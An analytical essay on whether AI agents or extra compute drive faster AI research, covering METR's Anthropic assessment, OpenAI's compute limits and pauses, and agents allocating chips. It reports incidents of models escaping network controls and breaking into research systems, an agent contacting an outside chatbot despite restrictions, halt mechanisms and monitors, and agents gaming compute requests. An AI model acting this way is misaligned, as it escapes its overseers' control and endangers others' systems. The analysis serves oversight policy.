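AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers are all as good as the world's best human researchers and think 50 times as fast as people. They can do 50 years' worth of thinking in one calendar year, but relative to their thinking speed, their chips are 50 times as slow.

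Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp with the same compute. The post estimates that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's entire output in a tenth of its year or less. The difference in labour between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp is at least as large as that between SlowCorp and NormalCorp. Anyone who thinks that losing labour would cripple a company should therefore expect a comparable gain from adding it, or explain why not. The post estimates that the gain would be 10 times or more, with a best guess of 20.

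One possible explanation is that cutting labour changes output more than adding labour does. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights, cutting labour to a fifth reduces output to a third, but multiplying labour by five raises output by only two-thirds.

The post answers that the compute used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025 and progress continued throughout, so it would be a strange coincidence if more labour stopped helping at exactly today's mix of labour and compute. Commenters objected that the largest training runs also grew, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run may have barely changed. Whitfill and Wu's two models differ on the same point, and the thought experiment can't settle it either.

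Another objection is that SlowCorp's researchers would hardly know what to do with 625,000 chips each, because companies developed today's methods with far fewer chips per researcher. Some of SlowCorp's failure would come from this mismatch, which makes labour look more valuable than it is.

Agents could also get around the near-frontier problem by deliberately aiming for a smaller final model, so that their chips could run many experiments close to its size. A rough estimate in the discussion below the post is that this would set them back by about four years' worth of algorithmic progress. If agents really made progress 20 times faster at the smaller scale, they would recover that within months.

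The argument works well as a check on people's intuitions but is of little use as a measurement, because the claim that AutomatedCorp gets 20 times as much done as NormalCorp is a guess. Even that guess implies steeply diminishing returns to labour, since AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as many researcher-years.

### Models of an intelligence explosion

The hardest test of a compute limit is a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own methods so quickly that years of progress take months or less without any additional chips. If that can happen, holding compute constant would not be enough to keep the pace of progress steady.

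Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, think preliminary evidence suggests that more AI labour can make up for scarce compute. Their calculation depends on r, the returns to research effort. Each improvement makes the agents more productive, but it also uses up an idea and makes the next one harder to find. If r is above 1, the gain in productivity outweighs the added difficulty and progress accelerates. Estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

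The calculation leaves out one possible obstacle, a shortage of compute for experiments. Chan and colleagues write that the limited data are evidence against a software-driven explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow. They also warn that the estimates of r come from years when compute was growing fast. Some of the progress credited to researchers' ideas may have come from the extra chips, in which case r would be lower with a fixed supply.

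In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models an intelligence explosion as requiring two improvements: agents must become able to do more of the tasks in AI research, and they must do them with less compute. If either improvement is too slow, the tasks left to humans or the fixed number of agents will limit progress. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, an explosion followed in 49% of cases. The model includes only inference compute, and Tadepalli says explicitly that it doesn't cover a shortage of compute for experiments, so the 49% assumes that experiments are never the bottleneck.

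Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close companies are to an acceleration that sustains itself without additional people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In their model, the acceleration sustains itself only if each additional point makes research at least 15% more productive. They put the gain since early 2025 at about 9% per point. This estimate is probably too high, because it relies on Anthropic engineers' own reports that Claude made them four times as productive. But the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon. They list compute bottlenecks among the best evidence against an acceleration.

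Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, expect compute to matter more. They measure the length of tasks that AI systems can complete by how long the tasks take people. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of this length. They tested part of the model on two families of open AI systems, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that ability rose steadily with training compute within each family. This is decent evidence that training compute matters when methods stay the same, but it doesn't show whether a large number of agents could find better methods on a fixed supply of chips.

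Ord uses "generation time" for the time a feedback loop takes to get from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. Progress can be very fast with a constant generation time, but it can't approach infinity within a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Cutting compute tends to lengthen it. On a fifth of the chips, the final training run for GPT-4.5 would have taken an estimated 450 to 825 days instead of 90 to 165. More AI agents wouldn't make those chips faster. They might find a way to reach the same ability with a shorter run, or keep improving an existing model without starting again, but Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far either approach can go.

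## How much of the recent speed-up inside AI companies came from extra compute?

Estimates of how much research slows without chips depend on guesses about how labour and compute combine. A company whose research has sped up could provide better evidence if outsiders can find out how much labour and compute it added. The most thorough attempt to find this out so far is an assessment of Anthropic published on 5 November 2026 by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models.

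### METR's estimate

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

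Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, where someone can check the answer, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence of a speed-up comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

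The interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look bigger than it was.

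However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Those models also make a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. There is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic sped up, but weaker evidence that it doubled its pace.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest. Anthropic staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration AI caused.

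METR was less sure what caused the acceleration, but it ruled out faster growth in training compute, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Experiment compute could still have contributed a lot, because a company can train its models on the usual schedule while running far more experiments.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It told METR the redactions were meant to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing material, which is much of what an outsider would need to separate the effect of agents from that of chips.

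METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. Publishing all the evidence might therefore not have settled the question.

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached any conclusion. The check might have shown whether capabilities research had been taking a growing share of the compute.

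An earlier case shows how much redaction can matter. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR used numbers from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

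Readers have to take much of METR's judgment on trust. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

### How much faster researchers would have to be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why a company's researchers must have sped up by more than a factor of two if its models improve twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

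Models improve because companies use more training compute and because they find better methods. If training compute grew no faster than before, better methods must account for the whole acceleration. If methods had supplied half of past progress, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If they had supplied two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra also arrives at roughly 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

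Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour must increase by the square of the increase in research speed, so making research 2 to 3 times faster requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and more labour is needed to keep up the pace.

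Cotra's figure is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the agreement could be a coincidence.

An estimate based on code output is lower. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. An informal analysis from July 2026 converts this into a gain in labour. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and agents helped only with that half, a Cobb–Douglas function puts the gain at the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. The result barely changes if coding and other work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other.

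Agents may also write longer code than people. If they use 1.8 times as many lines for the same function, the gain falls to about 2.1. Some of the new code may also be of little use. But agents also help with other work, and models have improved since the spring. The analysis's final estimate is about 2.5, with a lot of uncertainty.

A gain of 2.5 would be far too small if agents were the only thing that changed, but it could be enough if Anthropic had also greatly increased its experiment compute.

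### Tadepalli's case for compute

On 28 November, Tadepalli argued that this is probably what happened. Tadepalli used the function L^0.55 × K^0.45 from the previous section. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the exponents.

Suppose agents make every researcher four times as productive. The researchers have four times as many ideas to test, so each additional chip is worth more. If chips still cost the same, the company should keep buying them until an extra chip is worth only what it was before. In this function, that value depends only on the ratio of labour to compute, so the company should buy four times as many chips.

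If labour and compute each rise fourfold, research output also rises fourfold. Labour contributes a factor of 4^0.55, or 2.14, and compute contributes 4^0.45, or 1.87. In logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition, labour accounts for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that this reduces AI's share to 44% and attributes 36% to compute. The remaining 20% is unexplained.

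Some of what Anthropic's staff told METR fits this account. One researcher described being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. Another said that code was no longer a bottleneck and that only ideas and compute still were. According to Brinsa, a third said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. These comments suggest that agents increased the demand for experiments.

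METR did not expect experiment compute to be a significant bottleneck over the next twelve months. Tadepalli thinks this is true only because Anthropic can buy more chips, so a law against buying them could create the bottleneck. Tadepalli therefore thinks the decomposition favours rules that restrict research compute, such as the caps on R&D and training compute proposed by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. If agents alone had caused the speed-up, capping compute would seem not to address the cause.

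### Did Anthropic buy enough extra compute?

Tadepalli has no direct evidence that Anthropic used extra compute, and infers it from what a sensible company would do. The most questionable assumption is that chips keep costing the same. To expand research, Anthropic has to find more chips on the market or take them from customers and training runs, and both may become more expensive as the research expands.

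Tadepalli tests how far this could shift the result. Barlark reports that the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling for labour to get 80% of the credit it shares with compute. Alternatively, Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli thinks such a slow response is unlikely, and would be "shocked" if leading companies were not thinking hard about compute allocation every month.

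Spending figures give a rough check. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Most of this growth can't explain an acceleration, because only growth beyond the trend in METR's baseline period counts as extra. Compute was already growing quickly then, which helped to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

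Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion in 2025, which implies that its spending grew fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025. If that growth had continued, Anthropic would have been spending about $30 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. The actual rate was close to $40 billion a year, about a third more.

If research kept a constant share of total compute, a third more compute would make research only about 14% faster. On a logarithmic scale, that would explain roughly a seventh of a 2.5-fold acceleration and leave about six-sevenths for labour and everything else. This is much closer to METR's view than to Tadepalli's.

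This check is weak because the 2025 figure rests on projections and neither figure separates compute used for experiments from compute used to serve customers. Anthropic could have moved a lot of compute into experiments without spending more overall. But to match Tadepalli's account, research compute would have to be at least twice what its old trend predicted, which would require giving research a much larger share of the chips. Anthropic could settle this by publishing its experiment compute for each quarter since 2024.

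### Which cause should get the credit?

Suppose agents make labour four times as productive and the company responds by tripling its compute. Output rises by a factor of 4^0.55 × 3^0.45, or about 3.5. The gain in labour productivity accounts for about 61% of the increase in log output, and the extra compute for 39%.

If the company would never have bought the chips without the agents, one could reasonably say that the agents caused the whole increase. Without them, it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute, and output would have stayed at 1. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted this way, crediting AI with the effects of compute that was worth buying only because of AI. If so, METR could report 80% and Tadepalli 44% even if they agreed on everything that happened at Anthropic.

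A forecast of the effects of better agents should include the extra compute that companies buy because of them. Assessing a cap on compute requires a different estimate, of what would happen if companies kept the agents but lost the extra chips. In the example, output would fall from 3.5 to 2.1. Compute accounts for 39% of the increase in output on a logarithmic scale, but removing the extra compute would eliminate about 55% of the increase, because the extra labour is also less useful without it.

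How much a cap achieves depends on how easily labour can replace compute:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 4 times the labour and 3 times the compute | Output with 4 times the labour and no extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (equal weights) | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 (weights of 0.55 and 0.45) | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 2 (equal weights) | 3.5 | 2.25 |

Output with the extra compute is almost the same in all three cases, so we couldn't tell from a speed-up of 3.5 which one is true. Tadepalli's conclusion about caps is plausible, but it depends mainly on how important compute is assumed to be, and METR's data add little support. In every case, the cap would slow research but leave it faster than before the agents arrived.

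How extra compute is counted also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra describes it, the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. The doubling must also be plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, while the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. If extra chips bought because of AI count as a separate input, Anthropic could argue that it is further from the threshold, even though its models are improving just as fast.

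### What OpenAI's researchers would trade

OpenAI has the same difficulty separating the two causes, because its compute grew along with its number of experiments per researcher. It describes its measurements as preliminary.

OpenAI also asked 101 of its researchers how much compute they would give up to get their current coding agents back. The median answer was 30%, rising to 50% when the question was about January 2027.

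These answers imply a much smaller effect than the polls at Anthropic. With exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, losing 30% of compute reduces research output by about 15%. Giving up that compute to keep the agents is worthwhile only if they make research at least 17% faster, which requires a 34% gain in labour. Being willing to give up half the compute in January 2027 implies that agents would make research about 37% faster then. By comparison, a twelvefold gain in labour would make research almost four times as fast.

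Part of the gap may be a real difference between the companies or their models, but the questions also differ a lot. It is easy to say that an agent makes your work 12 times faster when nothing depends on the answer. A question that poses a trade-off makes people consider what they would lose, so it probably measures an agent's value to research better. But a researcher thinking only of their own compute allocation might accept a cut that would be disastrous for the whole company. The answer also depends on whether the agents' own inference comes out of the compute that remains.

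The 50% answer is also evidence against a very strict compute bottleneck. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour were 0.5 and the two had equal weights, a company that lost half its compute would need unlimited labour to match its old output. Researchers who would accept that trade must think labour can replace compute more easily than this, or that compute matters less than labour.

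This is compatible with OpenAI's expectation that compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. A research team might give up half its chips to avoid losing all its agents, but once it has plenty of agents, another chip may help it more than another agent would.

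## What happened when OpenAI restricted compute for its strongest model?

OpenAI's question about trading compute for agents was hypothetical, but between July and October 2026 the company did take compute away from some of its research. For one week it published figures on how it allocated the chips. The figures concern Astra, its strongest model at the time, which it released in early September as GPT-6 Astra.

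### From the July shutdown to the October restart

In July, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test got past the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into some of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume.

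On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training. A container is a sealed-off software environment where a model can run its code when it practises coding tasks during RL training. The service came back with significant extra restrictions, and RL training compute dropped sharply while teams rebuilt their work to fit them.

The company also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. TechSpot pointed out that the company never said when the slowdown began, but Condon (2026) dates the halt to July in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. On 18 August, the largest planned RL run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

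Some RL experiments on what OpenAI calls Astra-class models went ahead between 20 July and 6 August. More than half of the chips allocated to these experiments were for runs meant to test the new safeguards.

On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have reached "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI then restricted Astra to higher-security environments and began to monitor every use of the model with tools. Many Astra jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to these environments, starting with jobs for safety and alignment research.

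OpenAI began releasing Astra to customers days before 6 September, less than a month after imposing these limits, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

On 20 September, an agent in training got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from that day until 1 October. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) adds that the pause covered inference with tools, but not ChatGPT or the service that outside developers use. Condon reports that OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

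### Where the Astra chips went

In the week after 7 August, the chip allocation to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures cover only the RL workloads that OpenAI analysed.

OpenAI published percentages without chip counts, but the starting proportions follow from them. If A is the Astra-class allocation before the new limits and B is the allocation to all other models, then:

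0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B ≈ 2.9 × A

Other models therefore already had about 2.9 times as many chips as Astra. For every 100 chips in these workloads, the change looked like this:

| | Before the limits | The week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

Astra's share of the chips fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, but the total fell by only about 2%.

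This is what one would expect when chips are scarce. The limits made it harder to use chips for Astra, but the chips were still available, and other researchers had jobs to run on them. OpenAI says the pattern is "consistent with substitution" and matches the accounts of researchers, who found other uses for compute they could no longer use on restricted work. Company leaders did not need to order this shift. To keep the total down, OpenAI would also have had to cap all RL compute.

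The July shutdown, by contrast, affected a service that training jobs shared, so researchers couldn't avoid it just by switching models, and RL compute as a whole fell sharply. A limit seems to work better when it covers something all the alternatives depend on. Some of the chips may still have gone to work outside RL training, which OpenAI's figures don't cover.

### How far one week of data can be trusted

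AI companies rarely publish figures on how their compute use shifts after a restriction. But these figures cover only one company in one week, and the timing was unusual.

The allocation to other models might have risen in August even without the limits on Astra, because RL training was still recovering from the July shutdown and teams had been rebuilding their work for more than two weeks. If half of the rise would have happened anyway, the total would have grown to about 106 chips without the limits, and the actual total of 97.7 would be a cut of about 8%.

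The 59.2% fall in Astra's allocation is also hard to interpret, because the limits may not have caused all of it. Most of the Astra work before 7 August tested safeguards, and some of those tests may have ended regardless of the limits.

A week is also too short to show what happens once people adjust. Researchers probably had some jobs on other models ready, and might have run out of useful ones after a month. Or they might have finished moving their Astra jobs to the secure environments and reclaimed the chips.

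The most important missing figure is research output. Researchers had presumably put chips on Astra because they expected to learn more there, so the same chips were probably less useful elsewhere. If they learned half as much from an hour on another model as from an hour on Astra, the reallocation made up for only about 42% of the lost work, instead of 85%. How much less they learned depends on how well results from weaker models carry over to stronger ones. Whitfill and Wu reached two opposite estimates of how easily labour replaces compute because they didn't know this either.

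The data are therefore good evidence that a company reassigns chips quickly when it restricts one model, but despite the 2% figure, they don't reliably show that the restriction did OpenAI almost no harm.

### Did the reallocation defeat the restriction?

Whether it matters if total compute stays the same depends on what the restriction was for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the safety policy behind the August limits, requires safeguards while a Critical model is still in development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. The safeguards are meant to address the danger of what the model itself could do during training, such as breaking into other systems. For that purpose, total compute can stay the same as long as the chips run something less dangerous or run Astra somewhere more secure.

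By this standard the reallocation was harmless and perhaps even desirable. But *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the model that did most of the damage in July was an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Moving chips from Astra to "other models" could therefore mean moving them to models like that one. OpenAI did require monitoring for RL training and evaluations with tools on any model at least as capable as Sol, but the strictest controls applied only to Astra and to cyber-related work.

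If the purpose was to slow AI research, reallocating the compute defeated most of it, because a better training method that researchers find on a weaker model may also work on Astra or its successor. OpenAI encouraged the view that this was its purpose by saying in August that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" and putting "pacing" in the title. The two-week pause and the hold on the largest RL run did slow some work, but the limits of 7 August mostly moved work to other models.

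OpenAI draws a similar lesson. It writes that compute "remains valuable and flexible" under new controls, so discussions of pacing should consider how to use the restricted compute. OpenAI could, for instance, have reserved for safety research the 15 chips in every 100 that Astra lost. It gave safety work priority when moving jobs to the secure environments, but it didn't report what the other models' 12.8 extra chips were used for. A log of workloads by type, as Dean and Larsen propose, would show that.

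The limits were also milder than one might expect from the policy. According to the wording Fortune (2026) quoted in July, OpenAI will "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but Astra kept about 40% of its chips. This doesn't necessarily break the policy, because the evidence was preliminary and the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards. But the policy is voluntary, and OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of the internal group that recommends safeguards. The leaders decide whether a limit applies and how much work can continue under it.

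### What restrictions and pauses cost

A restriction lets work continue under conditions, so the burden of meeting them continues too. OpenAI says its new security standards took substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though this varies a lot between workloads. With a fixed number of chips, a 20% overhead reduces the inference available for the work itself by about 17%.

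This may have taken more compute from research than the Astra limits did. Suppose, for illustration, that half the chips in an RL job generate the model's attempts and the other half update the model. Monitoring the first half would reduce the work a fixed stock of chips can do by about 9%, compared with the 2% fall in the August figures. An advantage of this overhead is that researchers can't avoid it by switching to another model that OpenAI also monitors.

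A pause stops a whole category of work until someone decides to restart it. The company loses time and can also lose the benefit of compute it has already used. 北京商报 reports that OpenAI decided not to resume the training run behind the September incident, and to begin a new one with more measures to keep the model to its task. The compute used on the old run was therefore largely wasted. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI also sees a competitive disadvantage in pausing, since rivals can keep working.

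The September pause covered evaluations as well as training, which is a drawback because evaluations help a company find out whether a model is safe enough to continue with. In July and August, OpenAI partly avoided this problem by letting safeguard tests run on Astra while other work waited.

OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, during the September pause, but for a separate reason. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at its tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Holding back a release doesn't by itself take chips away from research.

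A pause also doesn't necessarily leave chips idle. OpenAI's allocation figures end in August, but its chips had plenty of other uses in September. Demand for Astra was so high that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Chips from a paused training run could in principle serve customers instead, which would reduce research compute and bring in money.

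The hardest part of a pause may be deciding when to end it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Under such a rule, a paused run would get no more compute until someone had presented evidence for continuing it. Kahn reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects progress to "increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring".

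### The 35-second halt

An emergency halt means stopping a particular job at once. OpenAI was slow to do this in September. Its monitoring system detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed.

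OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November, describes a central system for this purpose. The system connects to every job in the research infrastructure that runs a model, and stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, presents the system as one of several layers of protection.

Control Room cuts off output in the software that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no way to stop. The 35-second delay happens because this software stores its permission to run a model for a short time before checking again. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

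Half a minute still matters when many agents work at once. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem. A group that size does about 97 agent-hours of work in 35 seconds, and 25,000 agent-hours in two and a half hours.

The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act. Under the rules OpenAI published in August, the monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the job. If both steps take the full time, the halt accounts for about 1% of the delay. OpenAI has removed the second step in one case, so the system automatically stops a job if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

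A halt does little harm if the job can resume soon afterwards, so staff have less reason to hesitate than they would over a two-week pause. The bigger drawback is that Control Room is deliberately designed so that frontier models in research stop producing output if it breaks down, which means an ordinary technical fault could interrupt a great deal of research. Letting the models continue would be worse, because a model that managed to disable Control Room could then keep running.

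Stopping a model's output also stalls its RL training, which needs a steady supply of new attempts. But if an agent has already launched an experiment that trains a small model and generates no output, halting the agent could leave that experiment running, and someone would have to find it and stop it separately.

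## What changes when agents request and schedule compute themselves?

An agent that launches an experiment already makes a small decision about compute when it chooses how many chips to use and for how long. How much control people keep depends on which larger decisions agents take over, and on what people can find out before making the decisions left to them.

### Four degrees of delegation

A company can delegate decisions about compute to four different degrees:

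| What the agent does | What a person still decides | What that decision rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Runs jobs inside a fixed grant | The grant's size, purpose and duration | The project's plan and past results |
| Asks a person for more | Whether to approve each request | Mostly the agent's own arguments |
| Divides a grant among other agents | The total, and the lead agent's instructions | The lead agent's summary of the work |
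| Sets budgets for a whole research programme | The programme's total and aims, and whether to stop it | Results that the agents select and report |

Further down the table, people make fewer decisions, each covering more chips, and rely more on information from the agents whose budgets they are setting. A manager who sets a fixed grant can check the project's record without asking an agent, but one who funds a whole programme run by agents would mostly see what those agents chose to report.

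Most documented practice is in the top row. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents still need help with longer tasks. Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

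OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six phases of AI research: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August, agents were producing more in every category, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning, which includes allocating compute, was still a minimal share of the output.

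Monitoring can turn into allocation, though. An agent that watches a training run is well placed to stop it when something goes wrong, and stopping it frees the chips for other work. Udinmwen reported that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks. If they could also stop runs, some of their failures would become allocation mistakes, such as ending a good run or leaving a broken one going. For example, a broken 80-chip run that continues for eight hours wastes 640 chip-hours.

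Agents also already allocate some compute to other agents, because each subagent they start uses inference compute. In September, OpenAI reported that a growing number of its researchers were running four or more agents at once, counting subagents. That count doesn't show how often an agent, rather than a person, decided to start another agent.

People at OpenAI still set the budgets for whole programmes. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on a workshop with participants from AI companies, government and universities, lists allocating compute as one of a research scientist's tasks, along with designing experiments and prioritising ideas. It also reports that AI was most useful for engineering tasks, especially coding. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028, and such a system would probably have to make at least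 some of the scientist's choices.

### An agent that chose its own number of chips

Modal, a cloud company that rents out chips by usage, has published a detailed example of an agent scaling its own compute. Someone at Modal set Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to work on an OpenAI competition to make the best language model that fits into 16 megabytes, then went to sleep.

The agent began with one chip to check that its code worked. It then tried about 40 settings in parallel on 40 chips, and later ran its five best designs on eight chips each. It dropped back to one or two experiments at a time to fix a problem, then scaled up to 40 chips again. When a final round brought no improvement, it released all its chips and stopped. In 15 hours it ran 113 experiments and used 238 chip-hours, compared with the 600 chip-hours it would have used by reserving 40 chips for the whole period.

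The agent had to compress its model, but the compression step ran on a CPU and exceeded the 45-minute time limit. The agent raised the limit to 60 minutes, then 90, then two hours, and every run still timed out. These attempts took five and a half hours of the night and more than 60 chip-hours, a quarter of the total. The agent then rewrote the step to run on a GPU, and the next experiment finished in 52 minutes.

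The agent broke no rule, because it was free to set its own time limits. But a limit that an agent can raise is only a default. A person who saw the third timeout might have asked why the step was so slow.

Modal was advertising its service, and this was only one run. Still, the run suggests that an agent can both match its chip use to its work fairly well and waste a lot of compute on the same night.

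On shared supercomputers, an agent can propose a range of compute for a job and let a scheduler choose the final amount within it. The agent in *Diamond Agent* (2026) sets the minimum and maximum after reading a description of the job. In a test with three kinds of work, all 33 jobs finished without anyone editing the agent's ranges.

The test also checked whether the maximum was too high. Extra hardware counted as useful only if doubling the hardware made the job at least 1.25 times as fast and the job used the addition efficiently enough. A company could use a similar check to catch oversized requests without understanding the research. But the check measures only how fast a job runs, not whether anyone should run it.

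### The information problem

Someone who requests chips usually knows more about the job than the person who approves the request, because they have seen the earlier results and have some idea of how likely the experiment is to work. The approver mainly sees the request. Human researchers take advantage of this too, as the inflated priority labels at Ai2 showed, but agents can write far more requests and argue for each one at length.

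Even a sophisticated allocation rule can fail if it relies on what requesters report. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (2025) analyses rules that allocate a scarce resource, such as GPUs, over many rounds. They set an internal price that rises and falls with demand. If everyone is honest, these rules make the best possible use of the resource within its limits. But a team that will need many chips next week can lower the price by requesting less this week. The paper finds that such manipulation can cause severe misallocation.

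An agent could also keep rewording and resubmitting a rejected request. Suppose a reviewer mistakenly approves one weak request in ten. If an agent submits ten versions of a weak request and the reviewer judges each independently, the chance that at least one is approved is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Showing reviewers the earlier rejections would remove much of this advantage.

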